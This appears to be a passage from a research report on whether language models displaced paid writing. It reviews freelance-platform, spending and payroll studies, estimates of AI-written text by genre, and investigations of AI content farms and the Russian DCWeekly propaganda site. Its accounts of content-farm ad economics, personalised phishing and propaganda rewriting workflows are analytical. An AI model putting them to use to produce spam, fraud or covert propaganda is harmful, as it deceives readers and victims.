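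Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients of exposed freelancers now give less weight to credentials and more to price. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

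Part of this result is arithmetic. As the paper acknowledges, some of the four contributions must shrink when demand falls, because they add up to predicted demand. The model also pools all job categories, and a profile that describes a Spanish translator identifies a category in which demand fell. The profile's contribution could therefore drop even if clients cared about translators' credentials as much as before. The rise in the contribution of price is harder to explain this way, but it is small.

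The gap in demand between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10% more in the last year. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by about 8% in the last year, but the shift over the whole period was too small to distinguish from chance.

Siddiq and Zhang then randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job categories 2,000 times. In the last-year comparison, 17% of the shuffles produced a change in the profile gap at least as large as the real one, and 12% produced a price shift at least as large. Only 0.5% produced both together. This evidence makes commoditisation plausible but does not firmly establish it.

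The finding that top freelancers lost *more* is weaker still, because the measures exaggerate losses among busy freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. On that scale, a writer who goes from four contracts a quarter to three falls by 0.22, while a writer who used to get one contract every other quarter and also loses 25% of them falls by only 0.09. Hui and colleagues' measure has much the same problem. The studies support only the conclusion that a high rank gave writers no visible protection. Teutloff and colleagues' counts of job posts, which do not have this problem, support the same conclusion.

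Other creative work may follow a different pattern. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), cited by Teutloff and colleagues, studied designers on a crowdsourcing platform after image generators appeared. Lower-tier designers left, while more capable ones moved to complex tasks. Writers who could change what they wrote may have made a similar move. In the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci and colleagues add that the remaining jobs in exposed categories were more complex and better paid, but the averages may have risen only because the cheap, simple jobs disappeared. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in budgets, and the number of applicants per post rose by about 22%, so the writers who stayed faced more competition.

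### Companies that moved their spending to AI

Job posts do not show what the client did instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) comes closer to showing this by following the spending of thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025. The data come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software and where Stevens is director of applied sciences.

Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these companies' spending that went to seven freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had bought freelance work in spring 2022 bought none in spring 2025. Some would have stopped anyway, since a company may need a freelancer for only one project. Stevens has no earlier three-year period for comparison. Total spending on the marketplaces began to fall only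 in the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with companies that had relied on them little. The heaviest users of freelancers later cut their freelance spending more and increased their AI spending more. For each dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on AI. The next-heaviest users spent 30 cents more, and Stevens expects the true figure to be between the two.

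The 3-cent figure is a ratio of two changes in spending. It has attracted attention as a measure of how cheap AI labour is, but it doesn't compare the price of the same work done by freelancers and by AI. It leaves out the wages of employees who now write the prompts and check the results, and spending on Google's and Microsoft's models. The paper's rounded estimates, a 15-point fall in the freelance share and a 0.8-point rise in the AI share, give about 5 cents. The heaviest users also had unusually high freelance spending at the end of 2021, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal.

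The data also don't separate writing from other work. One of the seven marketplaces, Toptal, is known mainly for software developers. Stevens found that many companies cut freelance spending while they bought AI, and the studies of job posts suggest that writing was a substantial part of the cuts.

Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a company blog post about the paper, gives two reasons why freelancers would lose work before employees. A company can let a contract end without paying severance, and freelance jobs are usually well-defined tasks, such as a single blog post, that need little knowledge of the company. Both reasons concern how companies hire and have little to do with how skilled the writing is. They would also apply to the freelancers influence operations hire through front publications.

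### Employed writers

Employees do a mix of tasks. A staff copywriter may also interview customers, brief designers and get legal approval for copy, and can spend more time on those tasks when a model writes the drafts. A fall in freelance writing therefore does not necessarily lead to a similar fall in employment.

The best-known payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) summarises its findings: employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed broadly stable. The estimate pools all the most exposed occupations, so it does not give separate results for copywriters, translators or reporters.

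This differs from the freelance studies, in which experience gave no protection, but a result from Teutloff and colleagues helps reconcile them. In the 59 clusters where a model speeds up the work but an expert still has to do it, posts seeking novices fell by about 15%, while posts seeking intermediates and veterans hardly changed. Experience seems to matter when somebody has to supervise the model, but little when a client can use the output as it is. Investigative reporting requires that supervision, so by this reasoning a newspaper would keep its senior reporters and hire fewer juniors, although none of these studies has tested this on newspapers.

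Kharazian and colleagues found no general loss of jobs at companies that bought AI. They matched Ramp's spending data with employment records for 21,559 US companies. Over the two years after adoption, the companies that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, than similar companies that adopted later. Companies that spent little showed no detectable change.

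The companies that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster, and Kharazian and colleagues' comparison with later adopters may not fully correct for that. The gains were concentrated in the information sector. The result is still consistent with Stevens' findings, because a growing software company can hire more engineers and salespeople while it stops paying freelancers for blog posts.

Government employment data give some support to the accountability argument outside writing. The economist Gad Levanon compared related occupations and found that work with clear rules was shrinking while jobs that carried accountability kept growing. According to Fast Company Middle East, employment of records clerks, bookkeepers and customer service staff shrank over two years, while management, engineering, science and law grew. But jobs that carry accountability usually also require judgement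 that is hard to write down as rules, so this comparison cannot show which of the two protects them.

### What the records miss

Employers in Demirci and colleagues' data filled as few as a quarter of their job posts. A 30% fall in posts means a 30% fall in hiring only if that share stayed constant, and it may have changed, since each remaining post attracted more applicants.

A missing job post also does not prove that a model wrote the text. The client may have used ChatGPT, given the work to an employee who used it, or decided not to publish anything. The freelancer loses the job in each case, but if nothing is published, it is not displacement in the sense used here. Teutloff and colleagues do not determine which of these happened.

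Platforms also lose work for other reasons, such as higher fees, a weaker economy or clients starting to hire their favourite freelancers directly. Difference-in-differences removes the effects of these causes only when they are equal for writing and the comparison group. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that freelance platforms cover a small part of the labour market and handle mostly short individual contracts, so findings from them are hard to apply to ordinary employment.

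The gap is wider for influence operations because no dataset records covert propaganda work. An operator hiring freelancers for a front publication would describe the job as ordinary article writing, so researchers could not distinguish its job posts from those for blog content. The closest legal equivalents are probably social media marketing and search engine optimisation, but Demirci and colleagues excluded both from their main analysis because demand for them was already following a different trend before ChatGPT.

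Low pay could also delay the switch to AI. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, concludes that the full effects of automation are unlikely to appear quickly while platform labour stays relatively cheap and companies are slow to adopt error-prone tools. When an American company began to automate, it kept one freelancer, whom the study calls Sierra, by finding her another role. She was grateful but resented the gap in wages and benefits that made her attractive to the company. Troll writers paid about $3 an hour are also cheap to keep, so the fall in commercial copywriting does not show that their employers switched to AI equally early.

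## Measurements of AI-written text by genre

Researchers can estimate how much public text AI wrote. This includes much of the text from troll farms, which do not disclose their payrolls. The estimates also cover genres missing from freelance platform data, such as spam and product reviews. They show where people use AI, but not whether anyone lost paid work.

### How researchers estimate the AI share

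One approach classifies each text separately. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector used for many of the figures below, was trained on labelled examples. Binoculars, an open alternative, compares how predictable the text is to two language models, because machine writing tends to be more predictable than human writing.

The other approach estimates the AI share of a whole collection without judging any single text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with texts from before ChatGPT. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation that includes this work, a model compressed these human texts into outlines and then expanded the outlines into new texts. The researchers could then compare word frequencies in human and machine writing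 on the same subjects.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of this month's sentences, about a quarter of all the month's sentences are machine-written, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. One word is weak evidence, so the method combines many words.

Both approaches make errors, and false alarms matter most when the true share is low. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and catches 90% of machine-written ones. On a forum with 10,000 posts, of which 200 are machine-written, it flags 180 machine-written posts and 98 human ones. The estimate is 2.8% instead of 2%, and people wrote more than a third of the flagged posts. On another forum, where the true share is 0.5%, the detector flags 1.4%, so a fourfold difference between the forums appears as less than a twofold one.

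If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the estimate:

True share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first forum, this gives (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies this correction, called the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, to word-frequency estimates for scientific papers.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) estimates that 2.45% of Reddit posts were AI-generated, in data ending in July 2024. But the same detector flagged about 1.3% of posts in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the true share was probably closer to 1%. Such false alarms hardly affect the paper's figures for the publishing site Medium (37%) and the question-and-answer site Quora (39%).

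### Web pages, press releases and complaints

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used pages from before 2022 to estimate their two detectors' false-positive rates. The share was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov.

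The overall level is uncertain. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 33%. The Pew figure is the share the detector flagged, without a correction for the AI texts it missed. The two teams may also have differed in how much AI editing they counted. Both studies still rank types of site in the same order. In the Pew data for early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

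The low shares on university and government sites fit the accountability argument, but part of the gap may come from the age of the pages. Both studies count old pages that are still online, and institutions may keep more pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues did not adjust for age, but they did adjust for language, length and how well connected a site is, which narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 24 to 19 percentage points.

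Machine-written text was also more common on poorly connected sites, at 27.5% in the lowest of six tiers and 11.6% in the highest. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. Clients like these might once have paid a freelancer to write an "About Us" page.

Of the four other genres that Liang and colleagues compared, corporate press releases had the highest AI share. On Newswire, one of three distribution services they studied, it was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger companies, it was about 16%. The share was 17.7% in consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in August 2024, and 13.7% in press releases from United Nations country teams in the third quarter of 2024.

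The AI share of LinkedIn job posts by small firms was roughly 5% to 10%, but those data end in October 2023. UN press releases were at 10% in the same period, so much of the apparent gap between job posts and press releases comes from the different dates. For text from before ChatGPT, the method estimated an AI share of 1.5% for complaints and 2% to 3% for press releases, so false alarms explain only a small part of the later figures.

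Liang and colleagues found that the AI share rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. They suggest that adoption may have reached its limit, or that newer models may be harder to recognise. The Pew data give some support to the second explanation. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, words that models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "testament", appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026. Over the same two years, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. A method that relied on such words could have shown a plateau while machine writing kept spreading, so the 2024 figures for these genres may be too low.

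### Newspapers and scientific papers

Newspapers allow a better test of accountability, because the same detector can be run on different kinds of article from the same publisher. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Two of the researchers work for Pangram. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 4% as mixed human and AI writing.

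The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest average AI score, 27.7%, compared with 4.3% for articles about conflict and war. An editor can check a weather report against the forecast in a minute, but can't check a report from a war zone that quickly.

Many small newspapers do not seem to check their articles enough. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. A newspaper is accountable for its errors in principle, but one that expects few complaints may behave more like a content farm.

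In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of other articles at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. False alarms do not explain the difference, since the detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before ChatGPT.

Accountability alone does not explain the difference either, because opinion pieces are normally signed. Most writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists had a rate below 0.5%. Unlike a chief executive's career, a columnist's depends on the column. Guest writers can also check a draft faster than reporters, who have to confirm what other people said and did. A senator can tell from one reading whether a draft expresses her opinion.

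*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries, 2.2% of original investigations and 1.4% of research letters published in medical journals since January 2022.

But some signed, skilled writing now has a much higher AI share. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper about a detector for scientific text, reports that detectors judged up to 31.1% of passages in recent papers on arXiv, where scientists share papers often before journals publish them, to be AI-generated, depending on the month. In a separate test on peer reviews, the detectors flagged at least 90% of machine-written reviews but at most 3% of those that a person had written and a model had polished. The high share on arXiv therefore probably reflects more than grammar correction. Scientists put their names on these papers, but they can quickly check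 a machine-written description of an experiment they ran.

### Bulk spam and targeted fraud

Malicious email is the closest test of the claim, because spam and targeted fraud both deceive people but only the fraud requires much tailoring. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed emails from February 2022 to April 2025, using emails sent before ChatGPT's release to measure false alarms. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that models wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

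One explanation is that targeted fraud takes more skill. Channel Insider, a technology trade publication, reported co-author Asaf Cidon's view that such emails must be tailored to the victim's context. But models can do at least some of this tailoring. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers had a system search the web for information about 7,700 participants and write each of them an email. Almost three times as many people clicked on the links in these emails as on those in generic ones, and the personalisation cost very little. Posing as a particular company's finance director is harder, since it may require private details about invoices and suppliers. Getting such details would be harder than writing the email.

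Low volume may matter more. A fraudster who sends 20 careful emails a month, at 15 minutes each, saves at most five hours by using a model. A spammer who wants 10,000 differently worded versions of an advertisement could not write them by hand. Errors also hurt the fraudster more, because one implausible detail can waste weeks of preparation, while a spammer loses almost nothing when a recipient deletes a message. The difference between 51% and 14% is therefore what we would expect from the accountability argument, but the comparison cannot show how much of it is due to the consequences of errors and how much to volume.

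The detectors may also have missed a larger share of machine-written fraud emails than of machine-written spam, because fraud emails can be very short. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that the best detector's accuracy score rose by about 7.5% as social media posts grew from 50 to more than 150 characters. To explain the whole gap, the difference in miss rates between fraud and spam would have to be far larger. If the detector caught 90% of machine-written spam, about 57% of all spam would be machine-written. For the same percentage of fraud emails to be machine-written, the detector would have to catch only a quarter of them.

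Models can write a larger share of spam than the share of spammers who use them, so even the 51% figure does not mean that half of all spammers use models. Suppose 100 spammers each send 1,000 emails. If ten of them adopt a model and start sending 10,000 each, while the other 90 still send 1,000, models will write 53% of all the spam.

Many of the machine-written emails also seem to be reworded copies. Barracuda found variants of the same message and suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes lead author Wei Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. In the terms used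 earlier, this use of AI is mostly assistance, added volume and replaced copying.

### Product reviews and social media posts

A fake product review is perhaps the commercial text most like a troll comment, since it is short, persuasive and often written under a false name. Yet Spero (2025), the chief executive of Pangram, found in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* that only 3% of 30,000 reviews of Amazon's bestsellers were AI-generated.

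The low figure is weak evidence of how many fake reviews are AI-written, because most reviewers are probably real, unpaid customers. If 5% of reviews were fake and models wrote half of those, fake reviews would add only 2.5 percentage points to the AI-written share. Spam figures do not have this problem, since every email in that sample was unsolicited or malicious.

Spero's sample may also leave out many machine-written reviews. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) found that reviews flagged as AI-written received fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon and fewer "useful" votes on Yelp. If Amazon gives reviews with many votes priority on its product pages, fewer machine-written ones will appear there.

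Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors. They compared unverified reviews with verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience. In the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model, unverified reviews became more negative, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were attacking competitors.

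New models, not price cuts, drove this effect. This fits the cost models, where the usable rate matters much more than computing prices. However, the method cannot show how many reviews models wrote, and the verified reviews used for comparison may include machine-written ones. On Amazon, 93% of the reviews that Spero flagged had a "Verified Purchase" badge. If many verified Trustpilot reviews were also machine-written, the study would underestimate the effect.

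On social media, the pattern is almost the reverse of what the accountability argument predicts. Pangram measured the share of fully AI-generated posts that users of its browser extension saw between April and June 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the results:

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
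| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

404 Media, another technology news site, also reported that AI text was more common in posts than in comments. People usually post on LinkedIn under their own names, where employers and clients can see them, while Reddit users are mostly anonymous. LinkedIn users probably use AI more because they want the professional benefits of posting without the work of writing. Many Reddit users write for enjoyment, so they have little reason to let a model do it for them.

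These figures largely exclude the kind of text the claim is about. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Pangram excluded posts shorter than 50 words, which would rule out most troll comments. Visokay and colleagues likewise required at least 500 characters. Platforms also remove a lot of automated text before anyone can count it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments within a few months. Language models may not have written all of those comments, but the number blocked suggests that moderation partly explains the low AI share in visible comments.

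### How the order fits accountability

The next table ranks the genres by their most recent figures. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the studies used different detectors and some measured the share of whole texts while others measured the share of passages.

| Genre | AI share | Data end | Who is accountable for errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
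| Spam email | 51% | April 2025 | Nobody | Barracuda |
| Long LinkedIn posts | 41% | June 2026 | Named author | The Decoder |
| Scientific papers on arXiv | up to 31% | 2026 | Named authors | *SnapJudge* |
| .com web pages | 29.5% | August 2026 | Varies | Visokay and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases | 16–24% | September 2024 | Company | Liang and colleagues |
| Consumer complaints | 17.7% | August 2024 | Person complaining | Liang and colleagues |
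| Targeted business fraud | 14% | April 2025 | Nobody, but errors are costly | Barracuda |
| UN press releases | 13.7% | September 2024 | Institution | Liang and colleagues |
| American newspaper articles | 9.1% | September 2025 | Newspaper | Russell and colleagues |
| .gov web pages | 5.8% | August 2026 | Government body | Visokay and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces, three leading papers | 4.6% | September 2025 | Named author and newspaper | Russell and colleagues |
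| Amazon reviews | 3% | July 2025 | Hardly anyone | Spero |
| Other articles, same three papers | 0.7% | September 2025 | Reporter and newspaper | Russell and colleagues |

The top and bottom of the table fit the accountability argument, but much of the middle does not. A company can get into legal trouble over a false press release, yet press releases have a higher AI share than Amazon reviews. The time needed to check a text explains more of these cases. A press officer knows what the company is announcing, and a UN country team knows which project it has just opened, so both can check a draft quickly, as a business owner can with an "About Us" page.

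Small newspapers, small firms that post jobs and poorly connected websites all use more AI than their larger or better-connected counterparts. This may be because they have less reputation to lose, which would support the accountability argument, or because they have less money for writers. If an organisation could never have afforded a writer, its use of AI adds text without displacing anybody.

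Accountability may affect how people use a model more than whether they use one. At the three leading newspapers, about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and machine writing, so only about 0.6% of all opinion pieces appeared to be fully AI-generated. In the larger newspaper sample, by contrast, 57% of the flagged articles were fully AI-generated. A writer who combines her own text with a model's may still be doing the same paid work as before.

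A high AI share does not imply displacement, and consumer complaints are the clearest example. Without AI, most people who complain about their bank would have written the complaint themselves, for free. AI use in complaints was slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates, which suggests that models help people who find formal writing difficult. Displacement is more plausible for press releases, since companies often pay agencies or freelancers to write them. But Liang and colleagues had no data on who wrote the releases before ChatGPT or whether those writers lost the work.

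## Investigations of content farms and propaganda sites

A single site's archive can show what machine-written text replaced. Investigators have looked most closely at content farms, which publish large volumes of cheap text for advertising revenue, search traffic or propaganda. If these sites had human writers, then by the accountability argument their owners should have been among the first to replace those writers with models.

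### How many commercial farms there are

In May 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first count of sites that models seemed to have written almost entirely, identifying 49 in *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023). The analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce and then checked the sites with a text classifier (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The rise of AI-generated news websites*). The search worked because the operators were careless. One headline contained a chatbot's apology that it could not fulfil the prompt (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*).

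NewsGuard's later counts imply the following growth:

| Date of count | Sites | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | – |
| 19 May 2023 | 125 | about 130 |
| December 2023 | about 600 | about 70 |
| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | about 90 |
| 23 June 2026 | 3,749 | about 220 |

In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. The June total in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, implies slower growth.

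The counts depend heavily on how hard people look. NewsGuard (2023) announced that the number of sites had more than doubled in two weeks, but many of the newly counted sites probably already existed. By 2026, NewsGuard's analysts were using Pangram's detector to flag sites and removing false positives by hand. A detector can find farms that never publish a chatbot's apology, so part of the rise since 2023 must come from better searching.

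Which sites count also depends on the definition. NewsGuard's March announcement requires that a substantial part of a site's content is AI-written, that the site does not clearly disclose this, and that an average reader would assume people wrote it. The public tracker also requires strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight. A local newspaper that uses AI drafts without disclosing it, but has an editor check them carefully, could meet the announcement's criteria but not the tracker's.

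NewsGuard sells the resulting data to advertisers and technology companies, which gives it a commercial reason to describe the problem as large and growing. Its totals are probably still too low. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, had found 15,000 such sites in French alone by July 2026. Manach avoids detectors because he thinks they make too many errors. Instead, he checks whether the named journalists exist, how many articles they publish in a day, and which other sites share the same owner or advertising account.

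Manach also found that fewer than 300 operators had launched more than three-quarters of the sites, an average of at least 37 each. Some run more than 10,000. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how many people have entered the business.

### How a farm earns money

Most content farms depend for income on programmatic advertising, in which software places ads automatically and advertisers seldom check where they appear. Brewster, Fishman and Xu's *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (2023) identified 141 major brands paying for ads on AI-written sites. The researchers examined 217 sites and found 393 ads from major brands on 55 of them, according to Marketing Brew's *Ads for blue-chip brands are being served on 'unreliable' AI-generated sites* (2023). Google placed 356 of those ads, although its rules bar ads from pages of automatically generated spam.

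*Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* gives an average ad price of $1.21 per thousand views in January 2023. If a page carries three ads and the operator receives the full price (in practice, advertising companies keep a share), each page view earns 0.36 cents. An article that a freelancer wrote for $10 would then need about 2,800 views to recover its cost. At GPT-6 Luna's price of 50 cents per million output tokens, a 1,500-token article costs less than a tenth of a cent to write, so a single view covers it.

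When a model writes the articles, the site's fixed costs matter more than the cost of writing. If the domain and hosting cost $50 a year, about 38 page views a day cover that, however many articles the site carries. The operator can publish hundreds of articles and let most of them fail. Manach saw one supposed journalist publish 500 a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the chance that Google would recommend one. Paying freelancers $10 an article for that many would cost $5,000 a day, which would take 1.4 million views to recover. A model can write them for about 38 cents, which takes roughly 100 views.

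*Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) measured traffic to AI-written sites in France, using a panel of 20,000 people run by the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie. In October 2025, 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population, visited at least one of the sites in the study. But 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors that month, and visitors spent 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on ordinary news sites.

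Even these farms were unusually successful. Of the 8,900 sites Manach had identified by then, Krug and Manach started with 251 that had appeared among the 1,000 sites Google Discover recommended most. Discover is a feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's apps. Together, the sites had about 4.4 million page views a day, or 23,000 for each site that the panel visited. At the rate above, that would earn about $85 a day per site, but a few large sites pull up the average. Manach told Jordaan that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover.

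Google was the last site people had visited before 77% of visits to the farms. The operators paid nothing for this distribution, which seems to count against the argument that reaching readers is the expensive part, but they could not choose which of their articles Google would recommend. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) lists some of the stories that Google Discover recommended, including the end of banknotes in France and a 25,000-year-old pyramid under a mountain. This lack of control matters little to an advertising business, because a click on any story pays equally well. A propagandist needs people to read one particular claim, so free distribution of a random selection of articles is worth much less.

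Free distribution can also stop suddenly. Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. But by Manach's count, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in summer 2025 were AI-generated. Content farms produce so many pages that Google may block most of them and still recommend many farms.

Some content farms do not need readers. Their operators sell links to companies that want to rank higher in search results, and they publish articles to make the links look natural. These articles can be duller than text written for people, as long as search engines do not treat them as copies.

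### Whether the farms had writers to replace

Much of the text on the French sites seems to have replaced copying. Manach found articles translated from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others that a model had paraphrased to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". At least a quarter of the first 75 or so sites he found consisted of plagiarised articles. More than 40 French media companies took legal action against one site they accused of plagiarising about 6,000 articles a day. No farm would have paid freelancers to write that many, so these articles added volume as well as replacing copying.

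A smaller group of sites offers better evidence of displacement. Waugh describes former news sites that replaced their journalists with AI without telling readers. Manach told Jordaan that one of the three main French internet media groups had announced it would dismiss 40% of its employees. On some of its sites, half the journalists turned out to be AI inventions.

In the United States, Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-written articles. The sites' future was not secure even with human writers, so the job losses cannot all be due to AI. The company also had more to lose than a typical content farm. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that it stopped publishing after their investigation, at least temporarily.

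Propagandists can spread articles from these farms without running one or paying anyone to write. NewsGuard gives the example of CitizenWatchReport, which published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet, provides the clearest view of a propaganda site adopting AI. It had a professional template, constantly updated articles and invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. Clemson researchers had downloaded its archive before the story appeared. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between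 April and November 2023.

Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, often changing only the outlet's name to their own. After that date, a search for sentences from the articles found no match. The articles still had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as a story that another outlet, often Fox News or a Russian state outlet, had published that day. One article from the first day of this change included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

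Other leaked notes show that the operators asked the model for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and for articles that favoured Republicans over Democrats. They also had a model score possible source articles for importance. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax agency scored 75, with the explanation that the revelations could affect public trust in government. The model therefore probably helped choose the articles as well as rewrite them.

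Wack and colleagues found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the earlier period. They also report that the articles covered a wider range of topics. To measure this, they used a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about one topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the change from an article split 92/8 between two topics to one split 83/17. The average also rose when the researchers tried other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

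This is weaker evidence than it appears that the site covered a broader range of topics, because the researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero, while a site where every article was half about Ukraine and half about Joe Biden would score 0.69. The increase from 0.29 to 0.45 therefore means that individual articles mixed more topics, which could happen if the model added background or comment when rewriting them.

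The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. The operators had previously depended on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could add the slant to a neutral report or translate a Russian one. Articles covered guns and crime more in October than in June. On a second classifier, which scored articles from 0 to 1, guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but the increases remained when Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They accept, however, that the shift may have been an accidental result of adopting AI. A move from The Gateway Pundit to Fox News could change the mix of topics by itself.

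### Whether readers noticed a difference

Wack and colleagues then tested whether quality fell as output rose. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and showed them to American adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The analysis covers 880 people. After reading, participants rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

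Both the copied and the rewritten articles made readers more likely to agree with the claim, compared with a baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by about one hundredth of the scale, well within the range of chance. People were no less willing to share the rewritten articles than the copied ones.

The copied articles were a fairly demanding comparison, because other outlets had written them for real readers. Articles produced with a 2023 model apparently kept most of their effect, and current models would probably do at least as well. However, the result depends on only 20 articles, ten from each period. The researchers' margins of error account for repeated answers from the same respondent but not for chance in the selection of articles, so a different selection might have shown a larger gap.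 The participants had also agreed to read the articles, while few people may have read them on the real site.

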